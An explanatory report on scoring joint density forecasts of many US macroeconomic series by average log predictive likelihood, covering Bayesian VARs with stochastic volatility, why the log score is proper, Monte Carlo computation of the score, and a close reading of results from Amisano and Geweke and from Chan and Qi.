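# Comparing joint density forecasts of many macroeconomic series by average log predictive likelihood, one and four quarters ahead

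## What is forecast and how one quarter is scored

The average log predictive likelihood measures how well a model forecast a group of economic series. Economists use it to compare models that forecast many series together, such as output, prices, employment and interest rates, usually by the quarter. Each model produces a density forecast, which is a probability distribution for a future value rather than a single number. Once statistical agencies publish the outcome, the economist takes the logarithm of the probability density the model had placed on it, then averages these logarithms over many quarters. A higher average is better.

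Each forecast is a joint density forecast, a single probability distribution for all the series in the same future quarter. It describes how the series move together as well as how uncertain each one is. It implies a distribution for each series alone, called the marginal density forecast. It also gives the probability of combined events, such as unemployment rising while inflation stays high, which separate forecasts of each series cannot provide.

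### The quarterly panel

FRED-QD, a free quarterly database at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, is a common source of American series. In *FRED-QD*, McCracken and Ng (2021) aim to save researchers the work of collecting, splicing and updating data, and to let them compare methods on the same data. Their version has 248 series in 14 groups, including the national accounts, industrial production, employment, housing, prices, interest rates, money and credit, exchange rates, stock markets, and the balance sheets of households and firms. All but 38 of the series go back to the first quarter of 1959. The database converts monthly and more frequent series to quarterly values, usually by averaging.

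The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis posts a new vintage, a dated snapshot of the whole dataset, on the last business day of each month and keeps the old ones. Its *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page lists vintages up to June 2026. The newest quarter in a vintage is often incomplete because agencies publish at different speeds. For the second quarter of 2019, McCracken and Ng counted 41 missing values in the July vintage, 18 in August and none in September. A forecaster working in real time has to fill in the missing values or wait for them to be published.

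The models described here need series that are close to stationary, meaning that their mean and spread do not drift, but the database supplies most series in levels. Real GDP, for example, rises decade after decade, so its average is much higher today than in the 1970s. McCracken and Ng therefore recommend a transformation for each series, usually a difference or a growth rate. *Large Bayesian Tensor VARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Chan and Qi, 2024) uses 40 series from the database and four of these transformations. In the table, Δ means the change from the previous quarter.

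| Transformation | What the model then forecasts | Number of series | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The level | 1 | Hours in manufacturing |
| Δx | The change | 13 | Unemployment rate, federal funds rate |
| Δ log x | The growth rate | 22 | Real GDP, payroll employment, S&P 500 |
| Δ² log x | The change in the growth rate | 4 | Consumer prices, GDP deflator |

If real GDP goes from 100 to 100.7, the difference in logs is 0.00698, or roughly 0.7%. For consumer prices, the recommended transformation takes the difference again, which gives the change in inflation. If prices rose 0.5% last quarter and 0.8% this quarter, the model's data point is 0.3 percentage points.

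The choice of transformations affects the forecasts. McCracken and Ng ran unit root tests, which check whether a series wanders without returning to a fixed level, and the results did not always agree with the recommended transformation codes. They then forecast individual series from a few common factors extracted from the database. Forecasts of price series were usually more accurate when the factors used the transformations indicated by the tests, while for real and financial series the recommended codes more often gave better forecasts. So there is no single correct panel, and two papers that both "forecast consumer prices" may be forecasting different transformations of the series.

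### The vector autoregression

The standard model for such a panel is the vector autoregression, or VAR, in which each series depends on past values of all the series:

$$y_t = A_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + A_p y_{t-p} + u_t, \qquad u_t \sim N(0, \Sigma)$$

Here $y_t$ lists the values of all $n$ series in quarter $t$, and $p$ is the number of past quarters (lags) in the model. Each $A$ is an $n \times n$ matrix of coefficients; the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $A_1$ is the effect of series $j$ last quarter on series $i$ now. The term $u_t$ is the part of $y_t$ that the past $p$ quarters do not predict. It follows a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which contains the variances and covariances of its $n$ elements. Most authors also add an intercept.

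Each of the $p$ tables has $n^2$ coefficients, so there are $n^2 p$ in all, or 6,400 for forty series with four lags. Each of the forty equations has 160 of them. A sample from the start of 1969 to the start of 2024 has 221 quarters, and fewer than 221 usable observations. With so many coefficients for so few observations, least squares would fit a lot of past noise and carry it into the forecasts.

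Bayesian forecasters deal with this by choosing a prior, a distribution over the coefficients, before looking at the data. The most widely used is the Minnesota prior, which Doan, Litterman and Sims helped to develop in the 1980s. In its classic form, it shrinks the coefficients towards a random walk, where each series' next value equals its current value plus noise, so that only strong evidence moves them far from it. It shrinks the coefficients on distant lags more. In the software that Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak (2026) present in *Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions Using the R Package bpvars*, the scale of the prior variance falls with the square of the lag, so it is one sixteenth as large for the fourth lag as for the first. Many versions also shrink the lags of other series more than a series' own lags. For series already in growth rates, economists commonly shrink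 the coefficients towards zero instead of a random walk.

A constant $\Sigma$ is a second problem, since it implies that quarterly surprises were typically as large in 1995 as in 1975 or 2020. Stochastic volatility drops that assumption and lets the error variances change over time, according to a random process of their own. Common stochastic volatility does this with a single factor:

$$\Sigma_t = e^{h_t}\,\Omega$$

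where $\Omega$ is a fixed covariance matrix and $h_t$ is a number that rises and falls from quarter to quarter, so all the variances move in proportion and the correlations stay put. Cholesky stochastic volatility gives the model $n$ volatility processes instead of one:

$$\Sigma_t = B^{-1} D_t (B^{-1})'$$

where $D_t$ is a diagonal matrix of $n$ separate variances and $B$ is a triangular matrix that links the surprises to each other. The Cholesky version is more flexible, but because $B$ is triangular its results can depend on the order in which the economist happens to list the series. Chan and Qi point to work by Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Shin, who documented such differences between orderings in a similar model. The common version is free of this defect.

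### From density to score

A model $M$ with data up to quarter $t$ produces, for a quarter $h$ steps ahead, the joint density forecast

$$p(y_{t+h} \mid y_{1:t}, M)$$

The quarter $t$ is the forecast origin, the last quarter whose data the model may use; $h$ is the horizon, mostly 1 or 4; and $y_{1:t}$ stands for all the data from the first quarter of the sample to the origin. Before quarter $t+h$ arrives, this is a function that assigns a density to every possible combination of outcomes. Afterwards the economist puts in the combination that occurred, $y^o_{t+h}$, and the function returns a single number, the predictive likelihood. Its logarithm is the log predictive likelihood, or log score. Pajor, Osiewalski and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian ex Post Evaluation of Recursive Multi-Step-Ahead Density Prediction*, give the average in its usual form, which in the present notation is

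$$\bar{L}_h(M) = \frac{1}{N_h} \sum_{t} \log p(y^o_{t+h} \mid y^o_{1:t}, M)$$

The sum runs over all forecast origins, $N_h$ is the number of forecasts scored at horizon $h$, and the logarithm is the natural one.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that the literature uses both sign conventions, and that most recent theoretical work treats scores as losses to minimise. Readers comparing papers therefore need to check the sign. Macroeconomists who report log predictive likelihoods nearly always treat higher scores as better, as this report does.

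A Bayesian VAR does not settle on one set of coefficients. Its predictive density is an average over all the coefficient values that remain plausible given the data, and economists approximate that average by simulation. For any one set of values, though, the forecast one quarter ahead is a multivariate normal distribution with some mean $m$ and covariance matrix $V$, and its log density has three terms:

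$$\log p(y) = -\frac{n}{2}\log(2\pi) \; - \; \frac{1}{2}\log\det V \; - \; \frac{1}{2}(y-m)'V^{-1}(y-m)$$

The first term is a constant that is the same for every model forecasting the same $n$ series, so it cancels when those models are compared.

The second term contains the determinant of $V$, which measures the volume over which the forecast spreads its probability. If the series are uncorrelated, the determinant is the product of the variances. A narrow forecast has a small determinant, so this term raises its score regardless of the outcome. A forecast with strong correlations between the series also has a smaller determinant than one with the same variances and no correlation.

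The opposing term is the quadratic one, the squared distance between the outcome and the forecast mean, measured in units of the forecast's own spread. For a single series, it is the squared number of standard deviations by which the forecast missed. For several series, it also depends on the correlations. If two series move together under $V$, missing them in opposite directions lowers the score more than missing both by the same amounts in the same direction.

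Narrowing the forecast density improves the determinant term but worsens the quadratic term, and both effects grow with the number of series. If every standard deviation in a correct forecast of 40 series is halved, the determinant term improves by 40 log 2, or about 27.7 points. The quadratic term quadruples, which lowers the score by 60 points on average. The expected score therefore falls by more than 32 points, even though the overconfidence in each series looks modest.

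The level of a log score means little by itself. A density, unlike a probability, can exceed one, so log scores can be positive. They also depend on units. Expressing one growth rate in percent instead of fractions lowers every model's score by log 100, or 4.6 points, without changing the gaps between models. Chan and Qi rescale each series to mean zero and variance one, which puts all forty on a common scale. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, state that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of forecast situations. For a macroeconomic panel, that means the same series, transformations and quarters.

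### An example with one series

Suppose the surprise in quarterly GDP growth, in percentage points, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Three forecasters all get the mean right but claim different standard deviations. The first claims 0.5, which is overconfident, the second correctly claims 1, and the third claims 2, which is underconfident. The table gives their log scores for four possible outcomes and their average scores over a very long run of quarters.

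| Forecast standard deviation | Outcome 0 | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (overconfident) | −0.23 | −2.23 | −8.23 | −18.23 | −2.23 |
| 1 (correct) | −0.92 | −1.42 | −2.92 | −5.42 | −1.42 |
| 2 (underconfident) | −1.61 | −1.74 | −2.11 | −2.74 | −1.74 |

(The last column repeats the one for outcome 1 because the squared surprise averages exactly 1.)

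The correct forecast wins on average, but it does not win every quarter, and in most quarters it does not win by much. The overconfident forecaster beats it when growth lands within 0.68 points of the mean, which happens in about half of all quarters. Her largest possible gain is 0.69, when growth is exactly at the mean. When the outcome is 3, she scores 12.8 lower than the correct forecast, and she would need about eighteen quarters of the largest gain to make up the difference. The underconfident forecaster trails the correct forecast in about 83% of quarters and beats it in the rest, when growth is far from the mean.

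The score also penalizes a forecast that is too narrow more than one that is too wide. Forecasting half the true standard deviation lowers the score by an average of 0.81 points a quarter, while forecasting twice the true value lowers it by 0.32. A forecaster who is unsure about the economy's volatility therefore scores better by erring on the wide side.

### Why the logarithm

A scoring rule is any formula that turns a forecast distribution and an outcome into a number. It is proper if a forecaster cannot raise her expected score by reporting something other than her real belief, and strictly proper if every other report lowers it. The log score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Let $q$ be the true density and $p$ the density that the forecaster reports. The expected loss from reporting $p$ instead of $q$ is

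$$E_q[\log q(Y)] - E_q[\log p(Y)] = \int q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\, dy$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $p$ from $q$. To see that it cannot be negative, use the fact that $\log x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Setting $x = p/q$ gives

$$\int q \log \frac{p}{q}\, dy \;\le\; \int q \left(\frac{p}{q} - 1\right) dy \;\le\; 1 - 1 = 0$$

and changing the sign gives the result. The divergence is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are the same distribution. The 0.81 and 0.32 in the example are Kullback-Leibler divergences, and nothing in the argument depends on normality or on the number of series, so it covers a joint density for forty series just as well.

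The expected log score ranks models by their divergence from the true distribution, even if all of them are wrong. An average over fifty or sixty quarters only estimates that expectation. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) stress in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* that average scores have sampling error, which forecasters seldom report properly.

Averaging the densities without taking logarithms gives the "linear score", which Gneiting and Raftery show is improper. For the three forecasters above, the expected density at the outcome is 0.36 for the overconfident one, 0.28 for the correct one and 0.18 for the underconfident one. The overconfident forecaster therefore ranks first under the linear score, and she could do better still by claiming an even smaller spread. The logarithm prevents this because it gives a very low score when the density at the outcome is near zero.

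The log score is also local, meaning that it depends on the forecast only through the density at the outcome that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery cite Bernardo's 1979 result that, under regularity conditions, every proper local score for a density is the log score multiplied by a positive constant, plus a term that does not depend on the forecast.

People disagree about whether locality is desirable. Bernardo held that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions, while atmospheric scientists have argued for scores that give credit for near misses. Suppose inflation comes in at 4%, and two forecasts put the same density there, but one has its remaining probability between 3% and 5% and the other has a second peak at −2%. The log score gives both forecasts the same score, though many people would not consider them equally good. Gneiting and Raftery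 think sensitivity to distance matters most for forecasts with several peaks, and they discuss alternative scores that have this sensitivity. The objection to locality matters less for a VAR because its forecasts usually have one peak and the density falls steadily on either side, so a near miss scores better than a far one.

Gneiting and Raftery trace the log score to I. J. Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), the published version of a lecture he gave to the Royal Statistical Society in Cambridge in September 1951. In the lecture, Good proposed a way of encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and noted a connection with information theory. Econometricians arrived at the same quantity through Bayesian model comparison. In *Bayesian Comparison of Econometric Models*, Geweke (1994) defined the predictive likelihood of later observations given earlier ones and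 argued for using it to choose between economic models. Geweke and Amisano (2010), in *Comparing and evaluating Bayesian predictive distributions of asset returns*, later applied it to five models of daily returns on the S&P 500 between 1976 and 2005.

### The recursive exercise

Economists can get many scores without waiting decades by forecasting from past quarters and comparing the forecasts with the data that followed. For example, a sample might run from the first quarter of 1969 to the first quarter of 2024, with the last quarter of 2009 as the first forecast origin.

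1. Estimate each model on the data from 1969 up to the origin, and on nothing later.
2. Compute each model's joint density forecast for the first quarter of 2010 (one quarter ahead) and for the last quarter of 2010 (four quarters ahead). The second forecast has to allow for everything that might happen in the three quarters between.
3. Evaluate each density at the values that all the series took in the target quarter, and take the logarithm. This gives one number per model and horizon.
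4. Add the first quarter of 2010 to the data, estimate every model again, and repeat from step 2.
5. Stop when no outcomes remain to score, and average the numbers for each model and horizon.

This example yields 57 scores at one quarter ahead and 54 at four, because the first four-quarter forecast has a later target. The scored quarters make up the evaluation window. Some researchers drop the oldest quarter each time they add a new one, which keeps the estimation sample at a fixed length and stops the distant past from affecting the estimates.

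At one quarter ahead, the average log score has a direct Bayesian meaning. The density a model assigned to all the data from 2010 to 2024 is the product of its one-quarter-ahead densities, each conditional on all earlier data. The sum of a model's log scores is therefore the log of that joint density. The difference between two models' sums is the log of their predictive Bayes factor, the number by which the new data multiply the odds of one model against the other. An average advantage of 0.1 per quarter over 57 quarters adds up to 5.7, which multiplies the odds by about 300. At longer horizons, the product of the densities is no longer the joint density, and Pajor and colleagues point out that the average, though popular, then has no direct Bayesian interpretation.

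The factors in this product can also be examined one quarter at a time. Geweke recommended this as a check on the model, since an unusually low value means that quarter's observation was improbable given the model and all earlier data. A researcher who keeps the individual scores can also see which quarters produced a model's lead.

The coefficients in step 1 depend only on data up to the origin, but the economist who chose the forty series, the number of lags and the form of volatility had usually seen the whole sample. Geweke criticized econometric practice in general on these grounds. He argued that investigators typically use all the data at hand to select their models, and that even careful ones can tailor a model to quirks of the sample without noticing. He proposed judging models on observations that arrive after the models are built. A model published in 2024 and scored on 2010 to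 2024 has therefore passed an easier test than its table of results suggests, and the advantage is likely to be greatest for models designed with a particular episode in mind.

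## Computing the score from simulated draws

A VAR with stochastic volatility has no formula for its predictive density, so economists approximate it with posterior draws, which are parameter values simulated from their distribution given the data. They usually generate these draws with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which produces each draw from the one before it, so neighbouring draws are similar. A run typically produces a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of draws. Economists can compute a log score from these draws in several ways, and a poor choice can change the score by more than the difference between two models' scores.

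### Four estimators of a forecast density

Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, compared four methods for a single series. They recommend the mixture-of-parameters estimator. Once a parameter draw $\theta_i$ fixes the coefficients and the volatility, the forecast for the next quarter is a known distribution, usually a normal one. The estimator averages these densities over the $R$ draws:

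$$\hat p(y) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} p(y \mid \theta_i)$$

The other three methods discard the parameters and keep only one simulated outcome per draw. The normal approximation uses a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as those outcomes. Kernel density estimation centres a narrow bell curve on each outcome and averages the curves. The empirical distribution puts a probability of $1/R$ on each outcome, so it has no density and cannot produce a log score.

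Krüger and colleagues call an estimator consistent if its expected score approaches that of the exact predictive distribution as the number of draws grows, with the economic data held fixed. Under the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a popular alternative to the log score that gives credit for near misses, the mixture and the empirical distribution are both consistent whenever the forecast has a finite mean. The log score requires stronger conditions because it is so sensitive to the tails. For the mixture, they prove consistency only when outcomes lie in a bounded interval and the density is continuous and positive throughout it. That excludes the normal distribution, and with it nearly every VAR. They believe the result holds more widely, and note that numerical work often truncates the range anyway. The gap is also less of a problem for scoring, because a score needs the density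 only at the outcome, where the average converges by the law of large numbers. Kernel estimates need further conditions, on the width of the bell curves and on the dependence between draws, that are hard to check in practice.

The normal approximation is inconsistent under the log score unless the predictive distribution is normal, which it is not under stochastic volatility. Suppose half the draws give GDP growth a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, all with mean zero. The mixture has a standard deviation of 1.12, but a sharper peak and fatter tails than a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. If growth equals the mean, the mixture scores −0.63 and the normal approximation −1.03. At 1.5 the normal approximation scores higher, −1.93 against −2.46. At 4 it scores lower again, −7.43 against −5.57. Krüger and colleagues show that log scores from the normal approximation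 rank models exactly as a score based only on the mean and variance of the simulated outcomes would. They think this may do little harm in practice, as long as researchers know that they are ignoring everything else about the forecast.

To measure the differences, they simulated a case where they knew the exact predictive distribution, a Student t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom, and generated correlated draws that imitate MCMC output. Over 1,000 repetitions, the mixture came closest to the truth by a wide margin. Under the log score, it needed only 50 draws to beat a kernel estimate built from 20,000. The kernel estimate also varied widely between repetitions, even with large samples.

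In the economic test, Krüger and colleagues forecast quarterly growth in US real GDP using an autoregression with one lag and an error variance that switches between two values. They made one-quarter-ahead forecasts for 74 quarters, from the second quarter of 1996 to the third quarter of 2014, using the data vintages available at the time. The exact predictive distribution is unknown, so they measured how much the average score changed when they repeated the simulation with different random numbers. At each forecast origin they ran 16 separate chains, keeping 40,000 draws from each after discarding the first 10,000. The chains use the same model and data, so any difference between them is simulation error.

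The mixture's average score varied least across chains, at every sample size and under both scoring rules, and tended to be the best. Kernel estimates did poorly with few draws and varied substantially from chain to chain. Results at longer horizons were similar.

### From one series to dozens

A kernel estimate works only if some simulated outcomes land near the actual one, and with many series almost none do. This is true even in the easiest case, where the actual outcome equals the forecast mean and the series are uncorrelated. A simulated value falls within half a standard deviation of the mean 38% of the time, so for one series about 7,700 of 20,000 simulated outcomes are that close. For ten series, the chance that all ten values are that close is 0.007%, or one or two of the 20,000 outcomes. For forty series, the chance is about 2 in 10¹⁷.

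Wider bell curves reach more of the simulated outcomes, but they blur the forecast. Krüger and colleagues set the width with a standard rule of thumb, which gives about 0.15 standard deviations for one series with 20,000 draws. The multivariate version gives 0.76 for forty series with the same number of draws. At that width, the forecast standard deviation is about 25% too large for every series. If the true density is normal, this lowers the joint score by an average of 1.8 points a quarter, before any simulation noise.

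Every draw supplies a complete density, so the mixture does not need simulated outcomes near the actual one. This makes it the natural choice for joint scores, although it does run into numerical difficulties in high dimensions, as Krüger and colleagues expected.

### The algorithm one and four quarters ahead

One quarter ahead, the economist does the following for each posterior draw, based on data up to quarter $t$.

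1. Take the draw's volatility in quarter $t$ and simulate it one quarter forward, using the random process in the model.
2. Compute the forecast mean from the draw's coefficients and the latest data, and the covariance matrix from the simulated volatility.
3. Evaluate the multivariate normal log density at the outcome for all $n$ series together.

The forecaster then converts the log densities to densities, averages them over the draws, and takes the logarithm of the average. Dependence between the series comes from both the covariance matrix and the averaging. If some draws have high volatility in all series and others have low volatility in all series, large surprises tend to occur together in the joint forecast, even if the series are uncorrelated within each draw.

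In a four-quarter-ahead forecast, the VAR's last step uses data from after the forecast origin, so the forecaster has to simulate them.

1. Simulate the draw's volatility for quarters $t+1$ to $t+4$.
2. Simulate all the series for $t+1$, put the result into the VAR to simulate $t+2$, and do the same for $t+3$.
3. Compute the mean for $t+4$ from the simulated values, and the covariance matrix from the simulated volatility for $t+4$.
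4. Evaluate the normal log density at the actual outcome for $t+4$.

The last step is again to average the densities and take the logarithm. The calculation does not use the actual outcomes for $t+1$ to $t+3$, even though the economist already has them. Simulating in this order is valid because, as Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak show, the density of a future path is a product of one-quarter-ahead densities, just as the density of past data is.

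The economist can make the estimate less noisy by simulating only the volatilities. Once the coefficients and the volatility path are fixed, the series in $t+4$ are linear combinations of normal shocks, so their distribution is normal with a mean and covariance matrix that she can calculate exactly.

The two methods can differ greatly in simulation error. Suppose the series are uncorrelated and each follows an autoregression with coefficient 0.5, with all parameters known and constant volatility. For one series at a typical outcome, simulating the path with 10,000 draws gives the density with a standard error of about 0.5% of its value. For forty series, the standard error is about as large as the density itself. The exact calculation has no simulation error in this example.

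### Averaging densities, not logarithms

Suppose three draws have log densities of −50, −55 and −60 at the outcome. Numbers of this size are realistic, since the best one-quarter-ahead sum of log predictive likelihoods for 30 US series in *Comparing Stochastic Volatility Specifications for Large Bayesian VARs* (2022) was −8,035 over 180 quarters, or about −45 a quarter.

The average of the three logarithms is −55, but this is not the score. The score is the logarithm of the average density:

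$$\log\frac{e^{-50}+e^{-55}+e^{-60}}{3} = -50 + \log\frac{1+e^{-5}+e^{-10}}{3} \approx -51.1$$

The first draw, whose log likelihood is −50, supplies 99.3% of the summed likelihood. The other two add little to the sum but still count in the division by three, so the score is about log 3, or 1.1, below −50. Averaging the log likelihoods instead would be a mistake, because the result is never higher than the score and falls further below it the more the draws disagree. The error would be largest for a model with many uncertain parameters.

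The right-hand side of the equation also gives a numerically stable way to compute the score. This log-sum-exp step subtracts the largest log density $\ell_{\max}$ from every log density, exponentiates the differences, averages the results, takes the logarithm and adds $\ell_{\max}$ back.

$$\log \hat p = \ell_{\max} + \log\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} e^{\ell_i-\ell_{\max}}\right)$$

Double-precision arithmetic can store $e^{-50}$, but it rounds anything below about $e^{-745}$ to zero. With a large panel and a very unusual quarter, every draw's log density can be below $-745$, and a naive program returns a score of minus infinity. After the largest log density is subtracted from each draw's, the largest term in the sum is exactly 1, so the sum cannot round to zero.

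### When a few draws decide the score

Log-sum-exp prevents rounding errors, but it doesn't help when the sum depends mostly on one draw out of three. A joint log density adds up terms from all $n$ series, so small differences between draws accumulate as series enter the model. Exponentiating turns a gap of 5 points into a ratio of about 150. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) covers a related case, in which a researcher reweights draws from one normal distribution to represent another with a different variance. The variance of the weights grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the target variance is 1.5 times the simulated one, the weights have a variance of 0.15 in one dimension and about 314 in forty.

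A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It ranges from 1, when one draw has all the weight, to the number of draws, when all weights are equal. With the densities as weights, the three draws above have an effective sample size of 1.01. If ten thousand draws have an effective sample size of 20, the score may change visibly when it is recomputed with a new set of random numbers.

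The noise also biases the score downward. The simulated average density is correct on average (apart from any error in the draws themselves), but its logarithm falls more for an underestimate than it rises for an equal overestimate. If the true density is 1 and the simulation returns 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the average log score is −0.14 instead of 0. For small errors the bias is about half the squared relative standard error, so an error of 10% lowers the score by only 0.005 points. An error of 50% lowers it by more than 0.1 points. A longer evaluation window does not reduce it because the bias has the same sign every quarter.

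Simulation error in the score does not cancel when models are compared. *Sparse Bayesian time-varying covariance estimation in many dimensions* (2016) describes the problem for factor stochastic volatility models, in which a few unobserved common factors make the series move together. One way to score such a model is to simulate the factors for the next quarter and then evaluate each series separately. This is fast, but the paper calls it "extremely unstable in many dimensions", and the error grows with the number of factors. The method can therefore systematically undervalue models with more factors, so a researcher who relies on it could choose too few. The paper recommends averaging over the factors analytically, which leaves one full multivariate normal density to evaluate for each draw. This takes much longer, although matrix identities reduce the time when there are far fewer factors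 than series.

Computing time limits how many draws researchers can take, since the standard exercise re-estimates every model at every forecast origin. *Variational Approximation of Factor Stochastic Volatility Models* (2020) replaces the exact posterior with a simpler distribution that is faster to fit. Chopin, Fulop and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models*, keep the exact posterior as their target and go through the sample only once. They reweight a set of parameter draws as each observation arrives, which also gives the one-step-ahead predictive density. When the effective sample size falls too low, they duplicate the draws with high weights, drop those with low weights, and use MCMC to spread the copies out again. They applied this method with 7,500 draws to six monthly US series, far fewer than the thirty or forty in the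 panels that economists now compare.

Krüger and colleagues' use of 16 chains suggests a simple check. Repeating the whole calculation with new random numbers would show whether the ranking stays the same. This check is easier to explain to readers than most others.

### What a single parameter value costs

Skipping the averaging takes much less computation. The economist finds the posterior mode, the parameter value with the highest posterior density, plugs it into the model and scores the resulting normal forecast as if the parameters were known. Amisano and Geweke (2012), in *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models*, measured how much this lowers the score. For each of the 184 quarters from 1966 to 2011, they made one-quarter-ahead forecasts of seven US aggregates: the growth rates of consumption, investment, GDP and wages, along with hours worked, inflation and the federal funds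 rate. Each forecast used only data from earlier quarters, but in the revised form available in February 2012.

Amisano and Geweke compared three kinds of model. The dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model derives its equations from a theory of how households, firms and the central bank behave. The dynamic factor model explains the same series and five others by three common factors. The third was a VAR with four lags and a Minnesota prior. One version used growth rates for consumption, investment, GDP and wages, and the other used levels. The table shows how many points of log score, summed over quarters, each model gained when they averaged over the posterior instead of using the mode.

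| Model | Parameters | 1966–1984 | 1985–2007 | 2008–2011 | All 184 quarters | Gain per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGE | 39 | 33.31 | −2.67 | 0.55 | 31.20 | 0.17 |
| Dynamic factor | 99 | 40.43 | 5.60 | 5.21 | 51.24 | 0.28 |
| VAR, growth rates | 231 | 143.73 | −7.89 | 7.19 | 143.03 | 0.78 |
| VAR, levels | 231 | 154.13 | −6.31 | 11.72 | 159.54 | 0.87 |

(These are differences between the log scores in the paper. The paper prints 0.44 for the DSGE model in 2008–2011, but the scores differ by 0.55, which also fits the total. It gives the VAR 233 parameters in one place and 231 in another; 203 coefficients and 28 variances and covariances make 231.)

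Amisano and Geweke summarize the result as a 50.4% improvement in probability, meaning an increase in the geometric mean of the density at the outcome. They get this figure by spreading the average gain of the DSGE, factor and growth-rate VAR models, 75.15 points, over 184 quarters: $e^{75.15/184} = 1.504$. The same calculation for each model separately gives very different improvements, of 18% for the DSGE model, 32% for the factor model and 118% for the VAR in growth rates.

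Plugging in the mode makes a forecast too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty about the parameters. Depending on the series, that uncertainty contributed on average over the sample 2–4% of the forecast variance in the DSGE model, 4–6% in the factor model, 8–10% in the VAR in growth rates and 12–14% in the VAR in levels. The models rank in the same order by gain, but the shares look too small to explain the gains. If seven uncorrelated series followed the wider normal forecast, leaving out 10% of the variance would lower the score by about 0.02 points a quarter, not 0.78.

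Ordinary quarters cannot account for the rest of the losses. Amisano and Geweke trace the losses to outliers, quarters to which every model had given a low density. When an outcome is five standard deviations from the mean, the narrower forecast loses about 1.3 points on that series alone. In their calibration tests, extreme outcomes also occurred more often than the models implied, most of all for the federal funds rate.

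Short samples probably matter as well. The first forecast used 60 quarters of data, from 1951 to 1965, to estimate the VAR's 231 parameters, and all of the VAR's net gain came before 1985. Those years were also volatile, so the effects of short samples and volatility cannot be separated using the table. But short samples do not explain all of the gains, because the VAR in growth rates gained 0.45 points a quarter in 2008–2011, when it had about four times as much data. In the calm years from 1985 to 2007, the mode did slightly better for three of the four models, as one would expect, since a forecast that is too narrow does well when nothing dramatic happens.

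Plugging in the posterior mode instead of using the full posterior also changed which model scored higher. With the same data and priors, the DSGE model beat the factor model by 6.9 points over the full period under the mode, but lost by 13.2 points under the full posterior.

Averaging densities across models, as well as across draws, can improve the score. Amisano and Geweke gave a weight of one third each to the DSGE model, the factor model and the VAR in growth rates, and the combined density scored −1,036.7 over the full period, against −1,083.9 for the best single model. Bayesian model averaging, which weights models by their past predictive likelihoods, scored −1,085.0 because it soon put almost all the weight on the factor model. The version published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, Amisano and Geweke (2017), recommends both the full posterior and equal weights.

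## Forty US series, 2010 to 2024: reading a table of average scores

Chan and Qi scored four models on forty US series and reported the main result in a table of eight numbers. One of their conclusions, that a simple form of stochastic volatility forecasts better than a more flexible one, depends on a gap of 1.01 between two of those numbers. They do not say whether the scores are totals for all forty series or averages per series, which greatly affects how to interpret the gap.

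### One index for forty series

The Minnesota prior keeps all 6,400 coefficients of a VAR with forty series and four lags, and shrinks them. Chan and Qi, following an approach by Wang, Zheng, Lian and Li, restrict them instead. They stack the $p$ coefficient matrices into a three-dimensional array, or tensor. One dimension is for the series to forecast, one for the series that helps to forecast it, and one for the lag. In the simplest version, which has rank one, every coefficient is a product of three numbers:

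$$A_{k,ij} = a_i\, b_j\, c_k$$

Here $A_{k,ij}$ is the effect of series $j$, $k$ quarters ago, on series $i$ now. The model needs forty $a$'s, forty $b$'s and four $c$'s, so 84 numbers do the work of 6,400. A tensor of rank $R$ is the sum of $R$ such arrays and has $(2n+p)R$ parameters, which grows in proportion to the number of series instead of its square. (Chan and Qi do not state how many lags they used. The count changes little with $p$.)

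This is a severe restriction. Putting the product into the VAR gives the forecast of series $i$, apart from any intercept, as

$$\hat y_{i,t} = a_i f_t, \qquad f_t = \sum_{k=1}^{p} c_k \sum_{j=1}^{n} b_j\, y_{j,t-k}$$

The model reduces the past data to a single index, $f_t$, and its forecast of each series is a fixed multiple of that index, so doubling the index doubles all forty forecasts.

Such an index can have an economic meaning. Luo and Griffin (2022), in *Bayesian inference of vector autoregressions with tensor decompositions*, fitted a similar model to forty US series and estimated its rank from the data as three. One of the three indices peaks in recessions and has a correlation of −0.84 with payroll employment growth and 0.76 with the change in unemployment. Their model has five lags and 455 coefficients, where an ordinary VAR would have 8,000. The tensor accounts for 255 of the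 455, and the other 200 let each series depend directly on its own past. Chan and Qi's version does not include such terms.

### Four models, eight scores

Chan and Qi's data run from the first quarter of 1969 to the first quarter of 2024, and the evaluation window starts in the first quarter of 2010. The benchmark is a VAR with constant error variances and a "natural conjugate" Minnesota prior. This prior makes computation fast, but it cannot shrink the coefficients on other series' lags more than those on a series' own lags. The other three models are rank-one tensor VARs, one each with constant variances, common stochastic volatility and Cholesky stochastic volatility. The table gives their average log predictive likelihoods for all forty series jointly.

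| Model | Error variances | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR, Minnesota prior | Constant | −8.01 | −8.53 |
| Tensor VAR | Constant | −3.30 | −3.30 |
| Tensor VAR | Common volatility | −1.31 | −2.21 |
| Tensor VAR | Cholesky volatility | −2.32 | −2.66 |

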